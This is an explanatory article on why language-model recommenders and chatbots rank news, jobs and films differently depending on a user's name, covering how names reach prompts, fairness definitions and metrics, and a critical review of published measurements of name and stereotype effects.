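# Why language models recommend different things to people with different names: training data, name cues and repeated interaction

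## How a language model ranks items for a named user

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can rank news stories, job advertisements or films for a particular person. For example, a model given a few facts about someone and a list of headlines returns the headlines in an order meant to suit that person. Researchers have found that changing only the person's name can change the order.

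### From predicting text to ranking items

An LLM processes a passage as a series of tokens (words and fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing. Whenever the model predicts badly, the training procedure slightly adjusts its numerical weights. Developers don't have to supply information about who tends to be called Sophie. If the finished weights hold that information, it is mostly because the information helped with prediction.

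After pretraining, a model can continue a text but may not carry out a request. Developers teach it to do so in post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others, often based on human ratings. Post-training can also weaken what the model learned in pretraining. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, reports less gender stereotyping after reinforcement learning than before it. A bias measured in a base model, which is the model before post-training, may therefore be much smaller in the product.

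Collaborative filtering, the classic method of automatic recommendation, is older than LLMs. It uses patterns in what many users clicked or bought. If people who read stories X and Y usually go on to read Z, the system offers Z to the next reader of X and Y. The method needs a record of the reader's past behaviour, but not the reader's name or the text of the stories. A new user has no such record, a difficulty engineers call the cold start problem.

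An LLM can partly get round the cold-start problem because it works from words. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, cite earlier experiments in which LLMs matched a conventional type of recommender for users with almost no history. But a name could also matter most in a cold start, since it may be the only thing in the prompt that distinguishes one user from another. Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, had small open models pick and rank 20 titles for a user from a catalogue of 500. The prompt stated one attribute of the user, such as "a girl", or none. When the prompt added that the user was a fan of action movies, the lists for different attributes mostly became more similar. The study stated attributes outright and did not test names, though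 names would probably behave similarly in this respect.

The model has no separate ranking function. A developer gets a ranking out of it by writing a prompt. The example that Bito and colleagues give for films lists five that the user has watched (*John Wick* and *WALL-E* among them), then five candidates (*The Notebook* and *Goodfellas* among them), then an instruction to rank all the candidates by the user's preferences. *RecRankerEval* (2025) describes a fuller version with four parts:

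- a description of the task
- items the user liked and disliked
- a shortlist from a conventional recommender
- hints about how that recommender had ranked the shortlist

Catalogues are far too long for a prompt, so the LLM often reorders a shortlist that another system has already made. The Amazon book data that Bito and colleagues use covers 2.3 million titles, and Andre and colleagues found that even 1,000 items were more than their models could keep track of. The LLM can score the candidates one by one (pointwise ranking), compare them two at a time (pairwise) or order the whole list at once (listwise). *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026) compares pointwise and listwise ranking on identical candidate sets, so reranking shortlists is still current.

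In the listwise form the model writes out the ranking one item after another. Bito and colleagues express the probability of a whole ranking r₁, r₂, …, r_K, given an instruction, a history I and a candidate list C, as a product:

P(ranking | instruction, I, C) = P(r₁ | instruction, I, C) × P(r₂ | instruction, I, C, r₁) × … × P(r_K | instruction, I, C, r₁, …, r_{K−1})

In each factor, the text to the right of the bar consists of the prompt and what the model has written so far. If the prompt contains a name, every factor is therefore conditioned on that name. Nothing in this set-up restricts the model to using only the history for ranking and the name only for the greeting.

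### Jack, Sophie and three headlines

In *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) use a prompt with a slot for the user's name. It opens with "You are a ranking system now", followed by the named user's browsing history and an instruction to rank a list of candidates for that user. The slot appears twice, before the history and before the candidates.

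In an appendix they fill the slot first with "Jack" and then with "Sophie". There are three candidate headlines:

- A: some people think Mason Rudolph, an American football player whom an opponent hit with his own helmet, has received too little of the blame.
- B: a representative of Taylor Swift claims that her former record company owes her 7.9 million in royalties.
- C: a golfer has had the luckiest break in the history of the game.

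The model ranked the items A, B, C for Jack and B, A, C for Sophie. Xu and colleagues regard A as male-related news and B as female-related news, and interpret the swap as the effect of a stereotype. The golf story, C, stayed last for both users, which slightly weakens that interpretation if sport is considered a male topic.

This example illustrates what the researchers are looking for, but it is very weak evidence. Xu and colleagues give one order per name and do not state which model produced it, what browsing history they supplied or how often they ran the prompt. The number of runs matters because an LLM usually picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose that, whatever the name, the model put the football story first in half of its answers and the Swift story first in the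 other half. One run for Jack and one for Sophie would then give this contrast a quarter of the time, and the opposite contrast equally often. Eloundou and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why they never judge a chatbot by one or two responses.

Bito and colleagues measured how much rankings vary by running Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on lists of ten films. They compared the outputs with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of items and −1 when they disagree on every pair. For one type of list, which they did not shuffle between runs, the average was 0.90, meaning that about one pair in twenty changed order. When they reversed the candidate list, a typical figure was 0.67, or roughly one pair in six. With thirty films it fell to 0.47, more than one pair in four. By comparison, Jack's and Sophie's lists differ only in the order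 of one pair of neighbouring items.

List order is a second reason for caution. If a tester gives the model the same list in the same order for both names, list order can't be the cause of a difference between the rankings, but the difference might still disappear or reverse if the list were reordered. Small changes in wording can have the same effect. Eloundou and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT's mix of project ideas varied with the user's name when the request asked for "5" ideas, but was the same for both names when they replaced "5" with "some". A convincing test therefore needs repeated runs with many names and many lists.

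### How a name gets into the prompt

Neither the film prompt above nor the four parts that *RecRankerEval* lists include a name. On a news or jobs site, the name most likely comes from the account profile. The developer writes a template with a slot for the name, as Xu and colleagues did, and the site's software fills it in. An email address can also supply a name, since the part before the @ sign often contains it, and the domain may indicate the user's employer or university. Xu and colleagues tried university domains in place of names, reasoning that platforms can obtain email addresses just as easily.

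A user's name can reach a chatbot in more ways. The user may type it, paste in a résumé that includes it, or have mentioned it much earlier in the same conversation. Inflection's chatbot Pi asked every user for a first name. ChatGPT also lets users write custom instructions, a short profile that its software places before each conversation. The accompanying message, which Eloundou and colleagues reproduce, says that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when a request is directly related to the profile. That may discourage the model from mentioning the name, but the name is still among the tokens from which the model computes its answer.

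A name can also reach the model through memory, a feature that carries details from one conversation into later ones. In 2024, according to Eloundou and colleagues, the most common single memory in ChatGPT was the user's name, and the system had access to a name in about 15% of a user's chats. Users often do not ask for these details to be saved. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found that only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. The search for requests relied on words such as "remember" and "save", so it will have missed some unusual phrasings, but too few to change the result much. Personal data appeared in 28% of the entries. The paper reports names in 41%, which can only mean 41% of the entries with personal data, or about one in nine of all memories.

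Chatbots have since gained more ways to learn a user's name. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT can remember a name the user provides and may also use the account name where relevant, if the user has allowed it to refer to past chats. The page also lists connected apps such as Gmail as a source. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced that users in the United States could link Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Google's Gemini chatbot. A user's name appears throughout their inbox. The 15% figure from 2024 is therefore probably too low for today, though it is hard to say by how much.

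### Fairness to the user, the applicant and the author

People who call a ranking unfair may have different victims in mind. Suppose Sophie and Jack have the same background, and each asks an LLM which vacancies on a jobs site would suit them. Sophie gets nursing posts at the top of her list, while Jack gets engineering posts. The possible wrong here is to the user, which Eloundou and colleagues call a matter of first-person fairness. Researchers usually judge it by counterfactual fairness, which requires the result to stay the same if only the user's gender, race or similar attribute were different.

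Suppose an employer asks the LLM to rank fifty applicants, including Sophie. She isn't the user here, but she could lose an interview because of the ranking. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to people in her position third-person fairness. Most earlier research on algorithmic bias was about decisions like this, including loans, sentencing and résumé screening. The best-known experiment with names also studied hiring, but with human employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered thousands of job advertisements with fictitious applications, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. That figure shouldn't be applied to news recommendations, because the task, the decision-maker and the harm are all different.

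The two can also occur in one request. Eloundou and colleagues mention a user called Lakisha who asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily. A careless answer could be unfair to either of them. A small change of task also turns one question into the other. Andre and colleagues suggest that ranking users for a given item, instead of items for a given user, might show a model's biases more clearly. On a jobs site, that would mean ranking people as applicants for a vacancy.

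The people and firms behind the items also have an interest in how they are ranked. The reporter who wrote the golf story and the small firm whose vacancy is ranked fortieth both want readers. Researchers call fairness to them item-side fairness. An LLM could give Jack and Sophie identical lists, and so pass any test of fairness to users, while ranking every minor publisher at the bottom of both. One remedy researchers have proposed is to give unpopular items more weight in training. Xu and colleagues tried this against name effects, although it was not designed for that purpose.

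### From the text corpus to the click, and back

If the difference between Jack's list and Sophie's is not due to chance, a plausible explanation starts with the training data. Names like Sophie occur near some subjects more often than others in the text corpus. The model learns these associations in pretraining, though post-training may weaken them. When "Sophie" appears in a prompt, the model may infer that the user is probably a woman and rank items accordingly, or it may connect the name directly with the topic. Either route would shift the probabilities slightly and put the Swift story first.

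People tend to look at what is near the top of a list, so Sophie may well open the Swift story. If she does, the site adds the click to her history, and the next prompt contains both her name and a click that fits what the name suggested. Even a recommender that couldn't see her name would then have reason to offer her similar stories. If she scrolls down to the golf instead, her history starts to provide evidence against what her name suggested.

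If the operator trains a later model on her clicks, they can also affect how that model ranks items for other people. Operators differ in whether they do this. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user turns the setting off, but it doesn't use those from business accounts by default.

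## What implicit ranking unfairness is and how it is measured

Xu and colleagues use a strict test of whether a model treats groups of users equally: each possible ranking must have the same probability for every group. They use the term "implicit ranking unfairness" for cases where a model fails this test when the prompt includes only the user's name or email address and doesn't state their gender, race or continent.

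### The definition

In symbols, a model ranks fairly for user u if

P(L_K(u) | s_u = s) = P(L_K(u) | s_u = s′)

for every pair of values s and s′ of the sensitive attribute. L_K(u) is the ranked list of K items, and s_u is the user's value of the attribute, such as "female". The equation compares probabilities and not single lists, since rankings vary from run to run. If men get the Taylor Swift story first in 30% of runs, women with the same history should also get it first in 30% of runs.

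Xu and colleagues treat the model as a function f of what goes into the prompt. The list is f(p, v, s) in the explicit case and f(p, v) in the implicit case, where p is the prompt with its history and candidates, v is a non-sensitive detail such as a name, and s is the stated attribute.

Taken literally, the implicit case can't break the equation. If the history, the candidates and the name all stay the same and s isn't in the prompt, then changing s changes nothing that the model receives. The equation has content only if the name changes along with the group. The reading that fits the experiments is an average over names:

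P(L | s) = Σ_n P(n | s) × P(L | p, n)

Here P(n | s) is the share of people in group s named n, or the chance that a tester picks n to represent that group. The measure then compares the average treatment of men's names with that of women's names.

This reading also agrees with the older idea behind the definition. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a predictor as counterfactually fair if its output for a person has the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to another group. The comparison holds fixed only what group membership doesn't cause. Parents usually know a child's sex when they choose a name, so if Jack had been born a girl, his parents would probably have chosen a different name.

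Kusner and colleagues also explain why leaving out the attribute, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, doesn't guarantee fairness. They imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever looking at race. A name in a ranking prompt can have the same effect, because it can also correlate with an attribute the prompt leaves out.

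The browsing history is harder to handle, because Jack might have read different news if he had grown up as a girl. *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the definition to recommendation lists, and its causal diagram includes the user's history as one route by which sensitive features affect the list. Xu and colleagues keep the history fixed when they change the name, so they measure only the effect of the name in the prompt. A model would therefore pass their test if it ignored names but recommended different news to men and women because of what they had read.

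Other researchers define "implicit" differently. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) counts pronouns and social roles as implicit cues, including "a senior citizen", which nearly states an age. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) calls a test implicit if the prompt doesn't expose the user's attributes. Two figures for "implicit" unfairness are therefore comparable only if the prompts contained similar cues.

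### Same-group names, unisex names and reordered lists

Suppose the model puts the football story first in 70% of runs for Jack, 30% for Greg, and 50% for both Sophie and Emily. If the four names are equally common and the lists don't differ in any other way, the average is 50% for each gender. The model therefore meets the fairness definition for gender, even though it treats Jack and Greg differently. That difference might be unfair under some other attribute, such as age or class, or the model may just have picked up a quirk of one name.

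Young and Matthews (2026) point out in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that a test with one name per group can't distinguish a quirk of the name from an effect of the group. They used two names per group in part of their own study, which is better but still not many. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency-room triage, checks for this directly by swapping one name for another from the same gender and race, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If replacing Jack with Greg changes a ranking as much as replacing Jack with Sophie, the difference between Jack and Sophie is not evidence about gender.

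Unisex names cause a different problem, because the model can't tell a male Robin from a female Robin when their prompts are identical. If Robin is equally common among men and women, the name adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out. Even if the model treated every Robin as a woman, this would not count as unfair to the men called Robin under the definition.

Xu and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by using names that, by their count, each belong to only one gender. They collected 1,068 men's and 1,040 women's names from lists of popular first names in 229 countries and regions. Some real users have names shared by men and women, so a test on clearly gendered names probably overstates the average difference between men and women on an actual site.

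The third awkward case is a pair of lists that differ in order but not in topics. The lists for Jack and Sophie in the previous section are an example, since both contain the football, Swift and golf stories. If the difference in order persisted over many runs and many names, it would violate the definition. So would a persistent swap of two equally dull stories at positions 40 and 41. The definition separates fair from unfair but doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Xu and colleagues use two measures for that, one based on accuracy and one on topics.

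### NDCG and the U-metric

Both datasets record users' choices, which are clicks on Microsoft's news site in MIND and job applications in CareerBuilder. A tester can therefore check how high the model ranks the items that a user chose. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) turns this into a score between 0 and 1. In its standard form, a relevant item in position k earns 1/log₂(k + 1) points, which is 1 for first position, 0.631 for second and 0.5 for third. The tester adds up the points and divides by the highest total that any ordering could have earned. NDCG@3 counts only the first three positions.

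For the lists A, B, C (Jack) and B, A, C (Sophie), the result depends on which story the user went on to click:

| Story clicked | NDCG, Jack's list | NDCG, Sophie's list | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (football) | 1 | 0.631 | 0.185 |
| B (Swift) | 0.631 | 1 | 0.185 |
| C (golf) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column is the U-metric, which is the average distance of the groups' scores from their common mean:

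U = (1/|S|) × Σ_s |M(s) − M̄|

M(s) is the average NDCG of group s, M̄ is the mean of those averages, and |S| is the number of groups. With two groups, U is half the difference between their averages.

Xu and colleagues give the figures needed for a real calculation in an appendix, where they compare NDCG@3 with and without names:

| | No name | Male names | Female names | U (male and female names) |
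| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | 0.460 | 0.463 | 0.659 | 0.098 |
| Jobs | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.001 |

For news, the mean of 0.463 and 0.659 is 0.561, and each group's value is 0.098 away from it. For jobs, the two groups' values are nearly equal.

Male names hardly changed the news score compared with no name. The whole gap comes from female names, which raised accuracy by 0.199. U has no sign, so it doesn't show this increase. It would also be 0.098 if female names had lowered the score to 0.267.

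The datasets don't record anyone's gender, so the higher score for "female" users is for users to whom the researchers gave women's names, whatever their actual gender. Ranking as if for a woman matched these users' clicks much better, perhaps because MIND's readers prefer the kinds of stories that the model associates with women. But the jump is suspiciously large. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 in five different ways, NDCG@3 for news in the gender tests stayed between 0.432 and 0.454. They don't explain how adding a woman's name could raise a model's score to 0.659, and a replication would be useful.

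If a tester ranks the same candidates for the same users under different names, a real difference in average NDCG proves that the rankings differ, but U can be zero even when they do. For example, suppose half the users click the football story and half click the Swift story. Jack's and Sophie's orders then both average an NDCG of about 0.815, so U is zero although every user's list depends on the name.

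### Topics as keyword similarities

Xu and colleagues also measure what the lists are about. For each of six news topics and six job topics they join a set of keywords into a "topic sentence". They then use Llama 2 to turn each topic sentence T_j and each recommended item i into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The inner product of two embeddings, written e(T_j)ᵀe(i), is larger when the texts are more alike. They add up these products over all the names in a group and all the items recommended to those names:

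Z_j = Σ_n Σ_i e(T_j)ᵀe(i)

Finally, the softmax function converts the totals Z_1, Z_2, … into shares that add up to 1. The finding that men's names get more political news, for instance, is based on these shares.

The keyword lists are rather loose. The politics list includes "hurricane", while the life list includes "weather", "finance" and "technology". A group that got more storm reports could therefore seem to be getting more politics. This can mislabel a real difference between two groups, but it can't create a difference between groups that received the same items, because the embeddings don't contain the user's name.

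The formula also does not account for position. In the paper's own illustration of unfairness, Jack's and Sophie's lists contain the same three stories, so their topic shares are identical and the topic measure would be zero. The same is true whenever a model reorders a full list of candidates. The score can be nonzero only if the tester keeps just the top few items or the model leaves some out.

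Adding up scores before applying softmax can also make groups look very different only because one has more names. Suppose each name gets five items, and the average item is closer to one topic than to another by just 0.01. Over the 60 names from Oceania, the gap adds up to 3, and softmax gives the leading topic about 95% of the two topics' combined share. Over the 1,075 European names, the gap is nearly 54, and the leading topic gets practically all of that share. Xu and colleagues probably averaged or rescaled the totals in a step that the formula omits, because their charts don't show this pattern.

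### How large U would be by chance

Even a fair model would usually get a U above zero. The average scores of two samples of users are almost never exactly equal, and U counts every difference as positive, so chance differences can't cancel out. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved that measures of this form overstate the true disparity on average. In their simulations, the gap between the best and worst groups also overstated it.

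The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Xu and colleagues sampled 300 records per trial. Suppose each group has 300 separate users, whose individual NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. That value is an assumption, but a reasonable one for scores that are often near 0 or 1. The standard error of a group's average is then 0.4/√300, or about 0.023. If there is no true difference between G groups, the expected value is approximately

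E[U] ≈ 0.023 × √(1 − 1/G) × √(2/π)

which gives 0.013 for two groups, 0.015 for three and 0.016 for five. An equally fair model would thus look slightly worse by continent than by gender.

Against this baseline, the U of 0.001 for jobs is not evidence of a difference. The 0.098 for news is more than seven times what chance would give, so the sampling of users can't plausibly explain it. Lum and colleagues suggest correcting the variance between groups by subtracting the average squared standard error. For jobs the result is negative, which they treat as zero. For news the variance falls only from 0.0192 to 0.0187.

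Chance can account for a larger share of U when U is small. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to be fairer, and the lowest U they report afterward is 0.019, for race in job rankings. Under the assumptions above, three groups with no true difference would have an average U of 0.015, so there may be little unfairness left to remove, or at least little that a test of this size could detect.

The baseline is lower if the tester ranks items for the same 300 users under each name, since both groups then include the same easy cases. If a user's scores under the two names have a correlation of 0.75, the expected U for two groups halves to about 0.0065. The definition requires this paired design, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the reported U values come from it.

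Repeated runs and small changes in wording also add noise. *EQUITRIAGE* estimates the effect of repetition by running 500 cases twice with identical settings. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning altered almost as many answers (14.1%), so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. When they applied the same kind of control to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

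With a control like this, Yang and colleagues still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. An equivalent control for a ranking test would be to repeat prompts, reword them slightly and swap names within a group, then check whether changing the group has a larger effect than any of these. Xu and colleagues don't report such controls for their U values.

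### Reported values that exceed the maximum

Some of the published numbers have a more basic problem. If NDCG lies between 0 and 1, U has a maximum, which it reaches when some groups score 0 and the rest score 1. With five groups, the worst case is two groups at 1 and three at 0. The mean is then 0.4, the distances from it are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and their average is 0.48. The maximum is 0.5 for two groups and 0.444 for three.

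In the table where they compare ChatGPT with conventional recommenders, Xu and colleagues report these values for NDCG@5:

| Attribute | Groups | Expected U by chance | Largest possible U | Reported, news | Reported, jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2 | 0.013 | 0.500 | 0.203 | 0.220 |
| Race | 3 | 0.015 | 0.444 | 0.319 | 0.479 |
| Continent | 5 | 0.016 | 0.480 | 0.711 | 0.798 |

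The printed formula for U cannot produce either of the continent values or the job value for race. It can produce the gender value for jobs, but that value is hard to reconcile with the 0.001 in the appendix. The appendix counts three positions instead of five, but that should, if anything, make U larger. In the paper's results for fine-tuned models, U with five positions is a little over half of U with three.

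The reported values may be sums of the distances that were mistakenly never divided by the number of groups. Dividing them would make the continent values 0.142 and 0.160, and the news value for gender 0.10, close to the 0.098 in the appendix. But the job value for gender would still be 0.11, so this can't fully explain the discrepancy. Another possibility is that the paper's NDCG isn't on the usual scale. The printed formula discounts an item by the user's number instead of the item's position, which is surely a misprint, but it leaves some doubt about what was computed.

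The conclusions depend on which explanation is correct. As printed, the news value for continent is 3.5 times the value for gender. If the division is missing, the ratio is only 1.4. Comparisons between models for the same attribute would still hold despite such a mistake, but the absolute values and the comparisons between attributes are unreliable.

### Similarity to a neutral list

Many studies use a different approach that needs no record of what users clicked. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with a benchmark called FaiRLLM. The researchers asked ChatGPT for 20 songs or films for a fan of a given singer or director, then asked again with the fan's gender, race or another attribute stated. For each value of the attribute, they computed the average similarity between the lists with the attribute and the neutral lists without it. SNSR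 (sensitive-to-neutral similarity range) is the highest of these averages minus the lowest, and SNSV (sensitive-to-neutral similarity variance) is, despite its name, their standard deviation. FaiRLLM tests explicit cues, but the same calculations work for names.

The result depends on how one measures similarity. Zhang and colleagues use three methods:

- Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items in both.
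- SERP* gives more weight to shared items near the top of the list with the attribute.
- PRAG* is the proportion of pairs of items that appear in the same order in both lists.

Suppose the neutral ranking of the three headlines is A, B, C. Jack gets the same ranking, and Sophie gets B, A, C. Sophie's list contains the same items as the neutral one, so its Jaccard similarity and SERP* are both 1. Its PRAG* is 2/3, because one of the three pairs is reversed. SNSR is therefore 0 with Jaccard or SERP* and 1/3 with PRAG*.

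For films, Zhang and colleagues report an average PRAG* of 0.705 for the gender label closest to the neutral lists and 0.613 for the furthest, so SNSR is 0.093. Their SERP* values are harder to interpret. For music, the Jaccard similarities of about 0.78 imply that the lists share 17 or 18 of their 20 songs. That much overlap should put SERP* above 0.7, but the reported value is about 0.25.

SNSR also misses differences between groups whose lists are equally similar to the neutral list. Suppose the neutral list is A, B, C, D, men get B, A, C, D and women get A, B, D, C. Each group's list reverses one pair out of six, so SNSR is zero. Rotar and colleagues found an extreme case when they had three small open models write news recommendations for users of different ages. Adding any age cue changed the recommendations so much that almost nothing matched the neutral list. Because every age group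 was about equally far from that list, SNSR was close to zero by most methods, which would normally mean that the models were very fair. They therefore also report the average similarity itself.

Both approaches are still in use. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists SNSR and SNSV among measures of how much a stated attribute changes the output, and U computed from NDCG among measures for particular domains such as jobs. It adds that a difference in output may reflect a real difference in preferences and so need not be unfair. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) applies SNSR and SNSV to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, but its figures need checking. One row of eight SNSR values for Gemini's film recommendations is identical, to four decimal places, to the row that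 Zhang and colleagues published in 2023 for ChatGPT's music recommendations.

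## How much a name changes rankings and answers

Published estimates of how much a user's name matters range from an effect in under 0.1% of chatbot requests to visible shifts in the topics of a news feed. Most of these results are compatible, because the researchers gave models different tasks, counted different things as an effect and used models several generations apart.

### News and job rankings with 2,100 first names

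In ranking experiments from 2023, revised in 2024, Xu and colleagues put the roughly 2,100 names into the prompt and compared the topics that the models favoured for each group. The models are now old. They were several versions of GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at the time, and Meta's Llama 2. The news data, MIND, contains about 15.8 million records of what a million users saw and clicked. The CareerBuilder data covers 321,235 people who applied for 365,668 jobs between April and June 2012. The researchers used only records with more than five items in both the user's history and the candidate list.

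Averaged over the models, they report these skews:

| Names typical of | News | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men | more politics | more service jobs |
| Women | more life, health, art and sport | more medical jobs |
| Black people | more politics, less art | more service jobs, fewer in education |
| White people | | more business jobs |
| Asian people | | more education jobs |
| Africa | more politics | more service jobs |
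| The Americas | more education, health, art and sport | |

Xu and colleagues describe the directions of these skews in words but show their sizes only in charts. Some directions fit familiar stereotypes, such as service jobs for Black users, but few people would expect a stereotyping model to recommend sport to women and service jobs to men. The sport result also seems to conflict with the paper's own illustration, which treats a football story at the top of Jack's list as a male stereotype. Both could be true, since the illustration is one story and the result is an average, but the models were evidently not applying a simple rule that sport is for men. Because the averages pool several models, a skew could come mostly from one of them.

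The researchers repeated the news test with email addresses, using the domains of the top ten universities on each continent. The models gave more politics news to users with African domains and more sport to users with domains from the Americas, as they had with names. But they gave more health news to users at African universities, whereas with names they had given more of it to users from the Americas. Xu and colleagues call the two patterns similar, which is fair for politics and sport but not for health. Names and email domains also carry different information, since a Nigerian student in Boston may have a Nigerian name and an American email address.

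The effect on accuracy, described earlier, was just as uneven. Women's names raised the news score sharply, but names of either gender barely changed the job score. These experiments therefore don't support a single number for how much a name affects rankings.

Xu and colleagues also trained two conventional recommenders, DCN and GRU4Rec, on the same data. For gender in news, DCN had a U value of 0.104 and GRU4Rec 0.016, compared with 0.203 for ChatGPT. The systems received different information about gender, which limits the comparison. The datasets don't record gender, so the researchers used a classifier to guess it from each user's clicks and gave the guess to the conventional recommenders, while ChatGPT got only a name. The doubts about the scale of the paper's U values apply here too.

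### Film, music and college lists for users with a stated identity

Newer recommender tests mostly state the user's identity explicitly. They show how much recommendations can change when the model doesn't have to infer that identity, but not how much a name alone would change them.

The cold-start benchmark by Andre and colleagues, in which models pick 20 of 500 items for a user with one stated attribute, covers colleges as well as songs and films. The researchers compared each list with the one for a "neutral" user without any description, and averaged the results over all attributes and five runs. Their main measure is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity J. For two lists of 20, the number of shared items is 40J/(1 + J), which makes the results easier to picture:

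| Items | Gemma 3 (4B): divergence | Shared items, of 20 | Llama 3.2 (3B): divergence | Shared items, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleges | 0.55 | about 12 | 0.50 | about 13 |
| Songs | 0.27 | about 17 | 0.46 | about 14 |
| Films | 0.55 | about 12 | 0.54 | about 13 |

A stated attribute coincided with changes to seven or eight of the 20 colleges. That would matter to an applicant, but some of the change is noise, because two lists for the same neutral user would also differ from run to run. These averages don't separate that variation from any effect of the attribute. Llama's lists were especially unstable and sometimes repeated the same song several times, which Andre and colleagues think probably inflated its scores. They used Gemma for the rest of the study.

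The position-weighted score in the same table (SERP) doesn't help in judging how large the differences are. It gives a divergence of 0.77 for Gemma's songs, but the printed formula can't give more than about 0.27 for two lists that share 17 of 20 songs, even when the three missing songs are the top three.

When given no description of the user, the models recommended mostly Western films, so their lists for Western users were close to these neutral lists. A large distance from the neutral list may therefore only mean that the user differs from the model's default viewer. Andre and colleagues also compared Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) and found that divergence did not fall steadily with size.

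Sah and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with prompts of the form "I am a [attribute] fan of [director]", followed by a request for 25 titles. They used 1,000 film directors, 1,000 musicians and 31 values of eight attributes. For films, SNSR with Jaccard similarity (the gap between the values closest to and furthest from the neutral list) was:

- 0.260 for religion
- 0.151 for continent
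- 0.120 for occupation
- 0.071 for both race and country
- 0.041 for body type
- 0.035 for gender
- 0.033 for age

If the lists for one religion shared 21 of 25 films with the neutral lists, a gap of 0.260 would mean that the lists for the furthest religion shared only about 16. For gender, the equivalent gap is less than one film. These numbers may be unreliable because of the duplicated row of Gemini results mentioned earlier. A low SNSR for gender also doesn't prove that the lists stayed close to the neutral ones.

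The same study introduces a Personality-Aware Fairness Score for prompts that describe the user's personality. The score is 1 minus the average distance between each personality's similarity score and the mean. It has the same weakness, because a model that changed every list completely would get a perfect 1.

Gemini's small gender gap may be partly due to the prompt, which names the user's favourite director. Andre and colleagues argue that this provides so much information about the user's taste that the test is no longer a cold start.

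### Real requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI ran by far the largest test of names, using real requests. Eloundou and colleagues drew on 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers wrote between late 2023 and early January 2024. They had six OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) answer the prompts again as if the user had a different name. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer could have changed what the user wrote next.

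The researchers sorted prompts into 66 tasks in nine domains, from debugging code to writing a cover letter. Because these tasks cover about 30% of traffic, they also tested a random sample of all chats. They used 30 names from US Social Security data to test gender, and another 320 names to test combinations of gender and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). For each prompt, they generated answers for two names from each group, which gives four comparisons between any two groups.

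There were too many answers for people to read, so GPT-4o judged them. The researchers gave it a request and two answers, without labels showing who had received which. It had to decide whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would have to go to the woman. In an earlier version, the researchers included the labels. GPT-4o then called almost any difference harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the labels.

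The final score subtracts pairs in which the stereotype is the wrong way round. Suppose a request has two kinds of answer, one of which is stereotypically female. Women get it with probability p_F and men with probability p_M. Then

net score = p_F(1 − p_M) − (1 − p_F)p_M = p_F − p_M

In this simple case, the score is the difference between women's and men's chances of getting the stereotypically female answer, so random variation that affects both groups equally cancels out.

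In the project-ideas request described earlier, changing "5" to "some" removed the difference between names. The request contained the abbreviation "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and ChatGPT usually answered with projects for one or the other. A tester would report a clear gender bias after trying only the "5" wording, but none after trying only the "some" wording. An average over many real prompts is much less sensitive to such quirks of wording.

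On random chats, the average net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as those in the expected direction. Chance alone would have produced about as many of each, so names do have a small effect.

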